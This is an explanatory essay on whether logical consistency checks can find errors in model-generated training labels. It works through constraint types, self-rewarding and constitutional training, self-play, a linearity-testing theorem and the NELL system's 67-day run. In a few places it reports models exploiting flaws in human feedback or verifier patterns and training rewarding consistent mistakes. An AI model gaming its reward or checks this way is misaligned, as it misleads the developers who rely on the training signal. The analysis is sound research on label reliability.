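# Can Logical Consistency Checks Catch Errors in AI-Generated Training Signals?

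## Training labels made by models, and the checks applied to them

A logical consistency check tests whether a set of labels could all be correct at once. Suppose a model marks two solutions to the same sum as correct, but one gives 12 and the other gives 15. At least one of the marks must be wrong, and we can tell without working out the sum. Checks like this are easy to run and need no answer key. This makes them appealing for training language models, because models now produce many of the labels and there is often no human answer to compare them with.

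A language model first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. Its developers then use a training signal to train it towards a more specific goal. The signal may be a label on an item ("this solution is correct"), a preference for one answer over another, or a reward, which is a number attached to something the model did. Developers want the signal to match ground truth, the correct answer that someone could establish without relying on the labeller. Ground truth is easy to establish for a sum but hard for the question of which of two essays gives better advice, and a long proof may take an expert days to check.

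People used to supply most of these signals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the model being trained learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation grows more expensive as models reason at greater length and act over more steps, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors when tasks approach expert difficulty. In mathematics and programming, a program can do some of the checking by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests, but someone still has to supply the solution or tests for each new task.

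People are also unreliable judges of work they cannot do, and money does not solve this problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which models learned to copy the mistakes in human demonstrations or to exploit flaws in human feedback. Developers have responded by letting models do more of the labelling. A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces and that developers then use for training as if it were correct.

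### Three ways a model supplies its own signal

In self-rewarding training, a model grades its own answers and learns from the ranking. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and a modest amount of human data: 3,200 instructions with good responses, and 1,630 worked examples of grading, which they kept only where the grades ranked responses as people had. After that, the procedure adds only new prompts. The model writes four answers to each prompt and scores each answer from 0 to 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, which the procedure drops if their scores tie. Direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other without a separate reward model, then produces the next version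 of the model, which writes and grades the next batch. Yuan and colleagues ran this loop twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942. In later work, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the loop to single steps of mathematical reasoning, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which an answer's score is the log-probability that the model assigns to it.

Constitutional training replaces human judgments with written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They used about ten principles, whereas training from human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels. They also used prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. A helpful model answers such a prompt, then criticises its answer against a principle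 and rewrites it, repeating this several times. A pretrained model is trained on the final rewrites and then writes two answers to each prompt. A model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle, and a preference model learns from these choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness. Finally, the assistant is trained by reinforcement learning against the preference model. The method is still in use. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative took a similar approach with its model Apertus, using principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

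Self-play comes from games such as checkers, backgammon and Go, in which programs improved by playing against themselves. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) used it to set tasks. They split one agent into two players, Alice and Bob. Alice carries out some actions, and Bob has to undo or repeat them. Alice's reward grows with the time Bob takes beyond her own, which encourages her to set the simplest task Bob cannot yet do. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a language model, without any outside problems. In one of their three task types, the model writes a short program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program, and the result becomes the answer key. The same model then has to predict that result. As solver, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct prediction. As proposer,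 it gets one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) start three roles from one base model (a writer of problems, a solver, and a guide that scores the problems for relevance and clarity) and use Lean, a system that checks formal mathematics, to check each proof. Other systems have no such check on the solver's answers. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the solver in Agent0 trains on majority-vote pseudo-labels, which means its most common answer is treated as correct.

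These systems differ considerably in how much outside information reaches each label. An anchor is a piece of outside information that ties labels to ground truth. The Python interpreter anchors every answer it computes, and Lean anchors every proof it accepts, at least as a proof of the formal statement it received. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, human rankings anchored the grader at the start but were not used after that. A constitution states what the judge should look for, but nobody compares each of the judge's verdicts with an independent one. A label that has no anchor can only be checked against other labels.

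### Random and systematic errors

Yuan and colleagues noticed that their model's score for an answer varied from one grading to the next, so they sampled three gradings of each answer and averaged them. Averaging is the standard remedy for random error, a mistake that falls on one label independently of the others. If the errors in repeated gradings are independent and have a typical size σ, the average of *n* gradings has a typical error of σ/√*n*, so averaging three gradings cuts the typical error to about 58 per cent of that of a single grading.

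Systematic error has a common cause and pushes many labels in the same direction. Yang and colleagues list a preference for wordy answers among the biases of model judges. Suppose a judge adds half a point to every long answer, along with some random noise. Averaging a thousand of its gradings of one long answer would remove most of the noise but leave the score half a point too high.

Whether errors are random or follow a pattern matters more in training than in a survey, because a model can learn the pattern. In the experiments that Yang and colleagues review, training tolerated a controlled amount of noise from a verifier, but wrong acceptances that followed an exploitable pattern could keep a model's performance poor or make training collapse.

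### Kinds of constraint

A consistency constraint is a rule that any fully correct set of labels must satisfy. A set of labels that breaks the rule is called a violation, and at least one of its labels must be wrong. Because the rule follows from what the labels mean, it can be applied without knowing the right answers, as long as we know which items are related. The idea predates language models. *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, proposed learning many functions together under known constraints, such as that two particular functions cannot both be true of the same item.

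| Constraint | Rule | Labels that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Two incompatible labels cannot both apply to the same thing | 12 and 15 both marked as the correct answer to one sum |
| Subset | Whatever belongs to the smaller class belongs to the larger | One name marked "athlete" and "not a person" |
| Type | Whatever fills a role must be of the right kind | "Mayor of" linking a politician to the Danube, itself marked "river" |
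| Negation | A statement and its negation have opposite truth values | "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is not in Peru" both marked true |
| Order of preference | If A is better than B, B is not better than A | A preferred to B, and B preferred to A when the two swap places |
| Related probabilities | Two events together are no more probable than either alone | Rain on Saturday 30%, rain on both Saturday and Sunday 40% |
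| Agreement between repeated answers | The same question gets the same answer | Ten attempts at one sum, six ending in 12 and four in 15 |

Wen and colleagues give the general form of a check on pairs. For two items *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>j</sub>*, a function *c*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*, *y<sub>j</sub>*) equals 1 if the labels clash and 0 if they do not, and adding it up over all pairs gives a count of inconsistencies. A count of zero means that no two labels contradict each other under the chosen rule. It does not follow that the whole set is in order. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no pair contradicts itself, and the circle appears only to a check that takes three labels together. (Whether a circle is an error also depends on there being one scale of quality behind the preferences, which is an assumption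 about the task and less secure than the rule in the table.)

When a question has one right answer, disagreement between labellers shows that at least one of them is wrong, because mutual exclusion rules out two different answers both being right. But labellers can agree and still be wrong, since they may have learned the same falsehood from the same source, and ten samples from one model are hardly independent evidence. Agreement is therefore not a law of logic, which makes it an odd fit among these checks. Yang and colleagues likewise write that consensus between samples offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". On open-ended tasks, even disagreement doesn't show an error, since two good poems about the same subject should differ. Agreement does have the advantage of selecting an answer. If most labellers answer 12 and the rest answer 15, a vote picks 12, whereas mutual exclusion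 establishes only that the two answers can't both be right.

### Four uses of a check

The mildest use of a check is to warn that something has gone wrong without changing the labels. Yang and colleagues describe one such system, TTRL-Guard, which monitors the spread of a model's votes for signs that correct answers are disappearing and triggers an intervention before a wrong majority becomes entrenched.

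Checks can also filter out labels. CoT-Self-Instruct, a method for generating practice problems, keeps or discards problems with checkable solutions based on how consistent the answers are. ZeroGUI, which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, counts a task as done only when repeated judgments are unanimous, and does not show the judge the agent's own claim of success. Filtering reduces the amount of training data and probably removes hard questions disproportionately, because a model's answers vary more on them.

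Inconsistent labels can also be repaired, which means keeping the item and changing its label. In Wen and colleagues' procedure, a routine named ConsistencyFix lists the combinations of two conflicting labels that obey the rule and selects the one that scores best with the rest of the set. If two different answers are both marked correct, the rule excludes that combination but allows three others: only the first is correct, only the second is, or neither is. The rule can't decide among these three, so the choice depends largely on the probability the pretrained model assigns to each label given all the others. Yuan and colleagues used a more cautious repair when they compared finished models. They showed each pair of answers to OpenAI's GPT-4 in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted.

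Finally, a check can be used as a reward in training. In test-time reinforcement learning, which *ConsistRM* (2026) treats as a representative of label-free training, the model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. For the sum in the last row of the table, the six attempts ending in 12 get the reward whether or not 12 is right, and if the answer is 15, training pushes the model away from it. A check used as a reward changes what the model produces, whereas one used as an alarm examines labels that the model produced for some other purpose. Training therefore rewards any way of satisfying the check, including making the same mistake every time.

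All four uses depend on finding a violation. A wrong label, or set of labels, that violates none of the constraints applied to it is a consistent error, and such errors are easy to construct. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will never prefer both A to B and B to A, nor will it prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so all its mistakes pass the test for order of preference. Yang and colleagues see the same danger when the model that writes and the model that grades adapt to each other, because they may settle on conventions that are "internally consistent but externally invalid".

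People make consistent errors too. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators to read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which the man had written. The rule was that nobody could put A before B and also B before A, and the annotators never broke it. They were right on 60 per cent of the test posts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model trained on the true labels reached 80 per cent, so the posts did contain usable clues. About 40 per cent of the annotators' labels were wrong, but the check found no violations. This raises the question of whether any check in the table, in any of its four uses, can find labels that are wrong but consistent with each other.

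## What a broken constraint proves and what a satisfied one leaves open

A consistency check cannot find errors in labels that satisfy it. But constraints differ greatly in how many wrong labellings they let through, and labellers differ in how often they produce those labellings. Logic and simple arithmetic explain much of both differences.

### What follows from a violation

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) defines a constraint as a rule that if some inputs stand in relation *P*, their true answers stand in relation *Q*. For example, Argentina could win the 2026 World Cup only by getting through the group stage, so if a model gave a 50 per cent chance to winning and 40 per cent to getting through, at least one of those forecasts must have been wrong, but the rule doesn't show which.

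Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that hold without exception. This makes a check sound, meaning that every violation is a real error. It also makes the check less complete, since strict rules may miss errors that looser ones would find.

A violation also gives a minimum number of wrong labels, which is the fewest labels we would have to change to make the set consistent. There can't be fewer errors than this, because correcting every wrong label would make the set consistent.

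A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must have made at least one error if the three answers have a true order without ties. The minimum is only one because changing any one of the preferences removes the circle. If the true order is A, B, C, only the preference for C over A is wrong, so the minimum is exact. If the true order is C, B, A, the preferences for A over B and B over C are both wrong. All three can't be wrong, because reversing them all produces another circle. One or two of the preferences are therefore wrong, but any of them could be.

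Violations can far outnumber errors. Suppose a judge compares ten answers in all 45 possible pairs and makes a single mistake, preferring the worst answer to the best. Each of the eight answers in between forms a circle with those two, so that one mistake causes eight violations. To find the minimum number of errors, we have to count only circles that share no comparison, and forty such circles would prove at least forty errors.

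The same reasoning works for two judges. If they mark 100 answers as good or bad and disagree on 30, there are at least 30 errors between them, so they can't both be right more than 85 per cent of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, builds an alarm on this idea. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the program goes through the possible make-ups of the answer key (how many answers are good, how many bad) to see whether any would let all the judges reach it. If none would, at least one judge is below standard, though the alarm can't identify which. If the judges agree on all 100 answers, the alarm stays silent. (Other methods estimate each labeller's error rate, but they need further assumptions to do it.)

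### Four answers, one of them true

Suppose a model has to mark each of four cities (Canberra, Melbourne, Perth and Sydney) true or false as the capital of Australia, with the constraint that exactly one is true. Of the 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible labellings, four pass, and only one of those is right. The check therefore rules out 12 of the 15 wrong labellings and lets three through.

| Answers marked true | Number of labellings | Fewest changes needed | Possible number of wrong labels |
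|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 or 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 or 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A single wrong label always violates the constraint here. The model can pass with errors only if it makes two that cancel out, rejecting Canberra and accepting one of the others. Corrada-Emmanuel compares logical consistency to an error-correcting code, which detects only some patterns of error in a message, and the comparison fits this case.

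How useful the check is depends on where the errors come from. Suppose first that errors are random, and each label independently has a 0.1 probability of being wrong. All four labels are right with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 65.6 per cent, so the labelling is wrong 34.4 per cent of the time. A wrong labelling passes only if the Canberra label and exactly one of the other three are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9², or 2.4 per cent. The check therefore catches 92.9 per cent of wrong labellings, and 96.4 per cent of the labellings that pass are right.

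Now suppose the model has picked up the popular belief that the capital is Sydney. Every time we ask, it marks Sydney true and the other three false. Two of its four labels are wrong, and the check never catches them.

Most real labellers presumably make both kinds of mistake. In a set of 1,000 questions of this form, where 900 suffer only from random flips and 100 from a fixed misconception, about 410 labellings would be wrong. If we discarded every labelling that breaks the constraint, about 712 would remain and 122 of them would be wrong, so the share of wrong labellings would fall from 41 to 17 per cent. But the share of errors caused by misconceptions, which are the kind a model can learn, would rise from about a quarter to about four fifths.

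The wording of the rule matters too. If we require only that *at most* one answer is true, the labelling that marks all four false also passes, and the check catches 72 per cent of the randomly damaged labellings instead of 93. Worse, a model can pass on every question by marking every answer false. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with rules of the form "if P, then Q". A model that always marks P false satisfies the rule without learning anything about Q. For instance, a model could avoid violating the rule that every athlete is a person by never marking anyone as an athlete.

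### Reversing every label

A labeller can also separate true statements from false ones perfectly but swap the labels. A constraint can expose this error only if it is asymmetric, meaning that swapping every label can change whether the constraint is satisfied.

With two candidates, Canberra and Sydney, the correct labelling marks Canberra true and Sydney false, and the reversed labelling does the opposite. Both satisfy the requirement that exactly one answer is true, so the requirement can't rule out complete reversal. With three or more candidates it can, because the reversed labelling marks at least two answers true.

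The negation rule has the same weakness, because a statement and its negation form a set of two candidates. A probe that looks inside a model for something that obeys this rule may find the truth or its exact opposite. Preference rankings have this weakness too, since a judge that always prefers the worse answer produces a perfectly consistent but reversed ranking.

Other rules do break the symmetry. If a model correctly labels a violinist as a person and not an athlete, reversing the labels produces an athlete who is not a person, which breaks the rule that every athlete is a person. Reversal also breaks the rule that nothing is both a city and an animal if the data includes something that is neither, such as a spoon, because the reversed labels make it both. Reversal can also break the rule about related probabilities. If there is a 40 per cent chance that it rains on Saturday and a 30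 per cent chance that it rains on both Saturday and Sunday, subtracting each number from 100 gives 60 and 70, but rain on both days can't be more likely than rain on Saturday.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) ran into this symmetry in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, where they tried to estimate the accuracy of several classifiers without an answer key. If we replace every supposed true answer with its opposite, and every error rate *e* with 1 − *e*, the result fits the classifiers' outputs just as well. Logical constraints between categories often remove the ambiguity. Where they don't, Platanios and colleagues assume that most of the classifiers do better than chance. This assumption is modest, but it can't be derived by checking the labels against each other.

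### A theorem about passing

Even after we rule out reversal, a labeller can be consistently wrong in many other ways. A theorem from computer science describes one case exactly. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) introduced a test for functions that should satisfy *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*). We can treat the test as a consistency check on a labeller that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of *n* bits.

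Addition here works bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 110 + 011 = 101. A function is linear if it satisfies the equation for every pair of strings. Each linear function selects some of the *n* positions and gives 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and 0 otherwise. Since there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to select positions, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> linear functions.

The test picks two strings *x* and *y* at random, looks up the labels of *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and accepts if the equation holds. The theorem concerns labellers that nearly always pass:

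> If the test accepts *f* with probability at least 1 − ε, some linear function agrees with *f* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all strings.

The distance from *f* to the nearest linear function is the fraction of strings on which the two disagree. The first analysis, which covered more general kinds of addition, showed only that the probability of rejection is at least 2/9 of this distance. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* (Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, 1995) proved that over bits the probability is at least the whole distance, which gives the version above.

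O'Donnell (2012) gives their proof in a few lines in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. For each linear function *g*, let *c<sub>g</sub>* be the fraction of strings on which *f* and *g* agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. The squares of the *c<sub>g</sub>* add up to 1, and the test accepts with probability ½ + ½ Σ *c<sub>g</sub>*³. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest *c<sub>g</sub>* times the sum of the squares, and so at most the largest *c<sub>g</sub>*. If the test accepts with probability at least 1 − ε, then some *c<sub>g</sub>* is at least 1 − 2ε, and that *g* agrees with *f* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the strings.

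This result strongly supports consistency checks. For *n* = 10 there are 1,024 strings and 2<sup>1024</sup> possible labellings, a number with 309 digits. Only 1,024 of those labellings satisfy the equation everywhere. By the theorem, any labeller that passes nearly all the time must be close to one of these labellings.

But the test gives no information about which one, and all 1,024 pass every time. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of the strings. If the truth is a linear function, a labeller with a perfect record on the test has either no wrong labels or exactly half of them wrong. Reversal is not the reason, since a completely reversed linear function fails on every pair. (Adding 1 to all three labels changes the left side of the equation by 1 + 1 = 0 and the right side by 1.)

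We need true labels for *n* strings to identify the true function. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Lecture 16*, gives the argument for the strings that contain a single 1. Every other string is a sum of these, so its label follows from theirs. Other sets of *n* strings work too, as long as no string in the set is a sum of others. For example, the true labels of 110 and 011 determine the label of 101, so an expert doesn't need to label 101 as well. For *n* = 10, the true labels of ten strings chosen this way determine the labels of all 1,024.

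The equation can also repair scattered errors. The corrected label of *x* is *f*(*y*) + *f*(*x* + *y*) for a random *y*. If *f* agrees with a linear function *g* on a fraction 1 − ε of the strings, the corrected label equals *g*(*x*) with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This holds whether or not *g* is the correct function. If a labeller follows the wrong function on 95 per cent of strings, the repair tends to change the other 5 per cent to match it, including any labels that happened to be right.

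### How many anchors are enough

In the linear case, the constraint cut the possible labellings down to a short list, and the anchors narrowed that list to one. In neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules, the rules likewise narrow the options and other information has to settle which one is intended. A "reasoning shortcut" is the field's term for a labelling that obeys the rules but isn't the intended one. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) concludes that in many tasks the model doesn't have enough information to learn the correct concepts.

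*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example in which a network has to match four symbols to the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each digit once. The first and fourth symbols must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. Of the 24 possible matchings, eight satisfy these rules, but only one is correct. A true label for the first symbol also fixes the fourth, which leaves two matchings. A true label for the second or third symbol then identifies the correct matching, while one for the fourth would add no information.

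A search for simple confusions can also miss shortcuts. Suppose there are three symbols, and each must be one more than the symbol before it, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but moving every digit up by one does not, so three matchings of symbols to digits satisfy the rules. One true label is enough to identify the correct matching.

If *k* wrong labellings satisfy the constraints, and so does the right one, and each label has *r* possible values, we need at least log<sub>*r*</sub>(*k* + 1) true labels, rounded up, to identify the right labelling. We never need more than the number of places where these labellings differ. For the four symbols, these limits are two and four.

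Real rules vary widely in how far they narrow the choice. Takemura and colleagues examined eight benchmark tasks, again allowing each label only once. The rules left a single labelling in two tasks and one wrong alternative in two more. Of the other four tasks, one had 3,455 wrong alternatives left, one had 5,759, and two had at least 10,000 each. The counts for those four come from a handful of made-up examples, so full training data might rule out many more alternatives. When the researchers allowed repeated labels and added true labels step by step, the four tasks with handwritten digits needed only one or two true labels. One driving task needed 21 for its 21 outputs, so the rules saved no labels there, although the procedure doesn't look for the smallest possible number.

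The difference comes largely from how many labels each constraint connects. The linearity equation connects every string to every other, so a few anchors determine many other labels. The rule about four answers applies to one question at a time. For 1,000 separate questions it allows 4<sup>1000</sup> labellings, and knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't help determine the capital of Brazil. Unless something else links the questions, each one needs its own anchor.

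### When the constraint is false

All of this assumes that the constraint is true. If it isn't, a violation may involve no wrong label at all.

Words with two meanings are a common cause of violations. The rule that no company is a fruit holds for things but not for words, so a system that labels words will find good evidence that "apple" is both. *Which Noun Phrases Denote Which Concepts?* (Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2011) dealt with this in NELL, a Carnegie Mellon system that collected facts from the web, by labelling senses of words instead. Its program split "apple" into two items, a company and a fruit. On average, 87 per cent of the senses it created matched something real. However, the program created a sense for every category NELL had assigned to a word, so a mistaken category would produce a spurious sense, where before it might have broken the rule.

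Questions can also have two right answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) looks at items from the quiz dataset TriviaQA on which model judges disagree. The listed answer to one is Justin Trudeau, but the right answer depends on the date. The answer lists for other items mix right and wrong names.

Suppose two of the candidates in the four-answer example are true. The correct labelling then marks two answers true, so it fails the check, and all four labellings that pass are wrong. Our minimum of one error is also wrong, since the correct labelling contains none. A violation therefore proves only that either a label or the constraint is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, makes the same point about disagreement between people. Human experts agree on about 80 per cent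 of the comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. If every comparison has one right verdict, two experts who disagree on 20 per cent can't both be more than 90 per cent accurate. But disagreement on a comparison that has no right verdict is not evidence against either expert.

Logic alone can't show whether a violation comes from a bad label or a bad rule, but a few expert-checked labels often can. If an expert examines a sample of violations and finds every label in it correct, the rule needs changing. Without this step, the damage from a bad rule depends on how developers use it. If a rule wrongly assumes that every question has only one right answer, filtering with it would discard questions that have two. Using the rule to repair labels would be worse, since it would replace correct labels with wrong ones. As a reward, it would train the model to pick one right answer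 and reject the other.

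## Mutual exclusion and type checks

In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL). It read web pages continuously and used the facts it extracted as pseudo-labels to train itself to extract more. Explicit rules governed which labels could go together. NELL was still running in July 2017, which makes it an unusually long trial of mutual exclusion and type constraints.

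### One cycle of extraction and training

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes an early version of the Never-Ending Language Learner with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays in which league. The researchers supplied 10 to 15 examples of each and specified which categories were subsets of others, which pairs were mutually exclusive, and what kinds of things each relation could connect.

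Four programs proposed new facts. A pattern learner searched two billion sentences for phrases such as "mayor of X". Another program looked for lists and tables on web pages that already contained known members of a category. A classifier categorized phrases by their form, so it treated a phrase ending in "peak" as probably a mountain. A rule learner inferred new relations from stored ones, for example that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.

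A program called the knowledge integrator then selected which proposals to accept. A proposal needed either a probability above 0.9 from one extractor or support from several extractors. The pattern learner calculated its probabilities as 1 − 0.5<sup>*c*</sup>, where *c* is the number of accepted patterns that had picked out the phrase. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so a fact proposed only by the pattern learner needed at least four patterns.

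The integrator also applied the constraints. It rejected a category label if the phrase already belonged to a mutually exclusive category. It rejected a relation unless both arguments were at least candidates for the required categories and neither already belonged to a category that was mutually exclusive with the required one. The integrator never removed accepted facts, which the project called "beliefs". In the next cycle, the extractors retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs and proposed more facts.

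When a new label clashed with an older one, NELL always kept the older one. This works well as long as the older labels are more reliable. But if NELL had mistakenly labeled a company as a bird early on, a mutual exclusion constraint between the two categories would have made the integrator reject the correct label from then on.

Constraints also improved the extractors themselves. If no city is an athlete, every known city is a negative example for the athlete category, and the pattern learner can drop patterns that match both cities and athletes. *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning for Information Extraction* (Carlson et al., 2010) found that extractors trained under such constraints were significantly more accurate than extractors trained without them. With only about a dozen examples per category, an unconstrained learner can easily drift towards patterns that are too general.

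### The 67-day run

Carlson and colleagues ran NELL for 67 days, in which it completed 66 cycles with little human help. Every ten cycles, someone spent a few minutes reviewing the rule learner's new rules, and approved 92 per cent of them. By the end, NELL had accepted 242,453 beliefs. The researchers estimated its precision, the share of beliefs that were correct, by dividing the run into three periods and having people judge 100 random beliefs from each.

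| Cycles | Beliefs accepted | Correct out of 100 sampled | Implied number of wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90 | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71 | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57 | about 32,700 |

Weighting the three estimates by the number of beliefs gives an overall precision of 74 per cent, so about 64,000 of the beliefs were wrong. With samples of only 100, the true precision in the last period could easily have been ten points higher or lower. The fall from 71 to 57 per cent is only about twice its standard error, but the fall from 90 to 57 is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

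Carlson and colleagues give two explanations for the drop in precision. The first is that NELL extracts easy facts early, because they appear often on the web and in standard phrases, so its extractors must become more accurate just to keep the same precision on the facts that remain. The second is that wrong beliefs become training examples, which lead to more errors. Only the second is a fault in the training signal, since the first would lower precision even if every stored belief were true. The run doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, the researchers would have needed a second copy of NELL with the errors removed from its stored beliefs.

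Precision fell unevenly. The researchers also examined seven categories and seven relations separately, judging up to 25 beliefs from each per period. Precision stayed at 100 per cent for record labels and never fell below 96 for vertebrates, but for card games it fell from 40 per cent to 20 and then to 0. In the last period NELL accepted 2,472 card games, far more than before. If we multiply the estimates by the number of beliefs, these 14 categories and relations gained roughly 3,000 wrong beliefs in that period, more than 80 per cent of them about card games.

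NELL's "card game" entries came largely from casino spam, including phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list", which doesn't name anything. Mutual exclusion is of little use here, because it catches a wrong label only when the phrase also has a conflicting label. This phrase has no correct category, so NELL was unlikely ever to give it a label that conflicted with "card game".

### How "persistent cookies" became a baked good

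One error in the same run shows how a false belief could get past both the extractors and the constraints. It began with a true one:

1. NELL held the correct belief that cookies are baked goods.
2. Web pages about browsers often mention that "cookies are enabled in" some program. The pattern learner found a known baked good in that position and adopted "X are enabled in" as a pattern for baked goods.
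3. The pattern also matched "persistent cookies", the small files that websites leave on a computer, so the pattern learner proposed them as a baked good.
4. The classifier that judged phrases by their form had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, and it gave this one a high probability.
5. Two extractors now supported the proposal, no constraint blocked it, and the integrator accepted it.

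NELL could have blocked the proposal only if it had already believed that persistent cookies belonged to a category that excludes baked goods, and it had no such belief. The label was wrong but consistent with NELL's existing beliefs, so NELL accepted it and then used it as a training example for both extractors.

The researchers had designed NELL to use extractors whose errors were unrelated, which would make agreement between two of them good evidence. If two extractors each make a mistake on one item in ten, independently, both will be wrong on only one in a hundred. But these two had learned from the same belief about cookies, and the word's double meaning caused both to err. Carlson and colleagues concluded that the extractors' errors were not perfectly uncorrelated, but they thought the principle held up overall because more than half of all beliefs had support from several sources.

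They proposed an anchor in which NELL would pick out suspicious patterns and ask a person about them. A pattern such as "X are enabled in" is suspicious because it occurs with very few baked goods. One answer, taking a few seconds, would deal with everything the pattern had extracted.

### What a type constraint lets through

Type constraints can fail when the type is too broad. NELL's *productType* relation was supposed to link a product to the kind of thing it is, as in Acrobat Reader and "file". The second argument only had to be an "item", a general category near the top of the hierarchy, so NELL accepted pairs such as Microsoft Office and "PC". The relation's precision was 28, 44 and 20 per cent in the three periods, while that of the relation between chief executives and their companies stayed at 100 per cent. Carlson and colleagues suggest that a narrower category for kinds of product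 would have made the check stricter. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and *productType* was also harder to define. The judges argued over whether "graphics" was an acceptable type for Photoshop before marking it wrong.

The type check also required only that an argument be a candidate for its category, so NELL could accept Dublin Airport as a city in Ireland before determining whether the airport was a city.

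A stricter rule would have stopped both kinds of mistake, but no type constraint can catch a false fact when the items in it have the right types. NELL recorded the belief that Southwest Airlines had offices in San Diego. Southwest is a company and San Diego is a city, but the judges marked the belief wrong because the airline had no official corporate office there. The share of correct beliefs about which trophies teams had won fell from 88 to 44 per cent over the run, and a type constraint would accept any real team paired with any real trophy.

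### NELL up to 2017

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes the system seven years later, when it had grown to 293 categories and 461 relations, with more than a million constraints among its learning tasks. Most constraints were now soft, so breaking one counted against a belief but did not rule it out, and the integrator could delete old beliefs. By July 2017 NELL had stored about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them (3 per cent) with high confidence.

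To test whether NELL's reading had improved, the researchers retrained a version of it on its stored beliefs from each of 12 points between 2010 and November 2016. Each version ranked its 1,000 most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations, and the researchers checked about 11,000 predictions by hand. Mean average precision, which is high when correct predictions rank above wrong ones, rose over the period but stayed below 0.6.

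The rise is good evidence that a system can train on its own labels under constraints without collapsing. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the constraints, because NELL also gained new extractors and more web text. People also gave it 85,088 corrections in its first 802 cycles, nearly all of them pointing out false beliefs. The researchers left corrected items out of the test, but the corrections had still improved the beliefs each version trained on.

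Accuracy still varied greatly between categories. More than 95 per cent of the 1,000 most confident predictions were right for rivers and body parts, but well under half were right for authors in machine learning. Many of the wrong names in that category belonged to computer scientists in other fields, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute these errors to the lack of neighbouring categories. If NELL had also been learning about authors in human–computer interaction, mutual exclusion would have let it use them as negative examples for machine learning.

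NELL had also learned a rule that phrases ending in "layer" name positions in a sports team. Some do, but the rule also brought in "cloud layer", and NELL had no easy way to separate the correct cases from the errors. This is the cookie problem on a larger scale. Mitchell and colleagues conclude more generally that a system learning on its own "can at best detect only that it is internally consistent". They leave open when growing consistency guarantees growing accuracy, though they had begun to estimate the accuracy of NELL's classifiers from how often the classifiers agreed.

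### Types in formal mathematics

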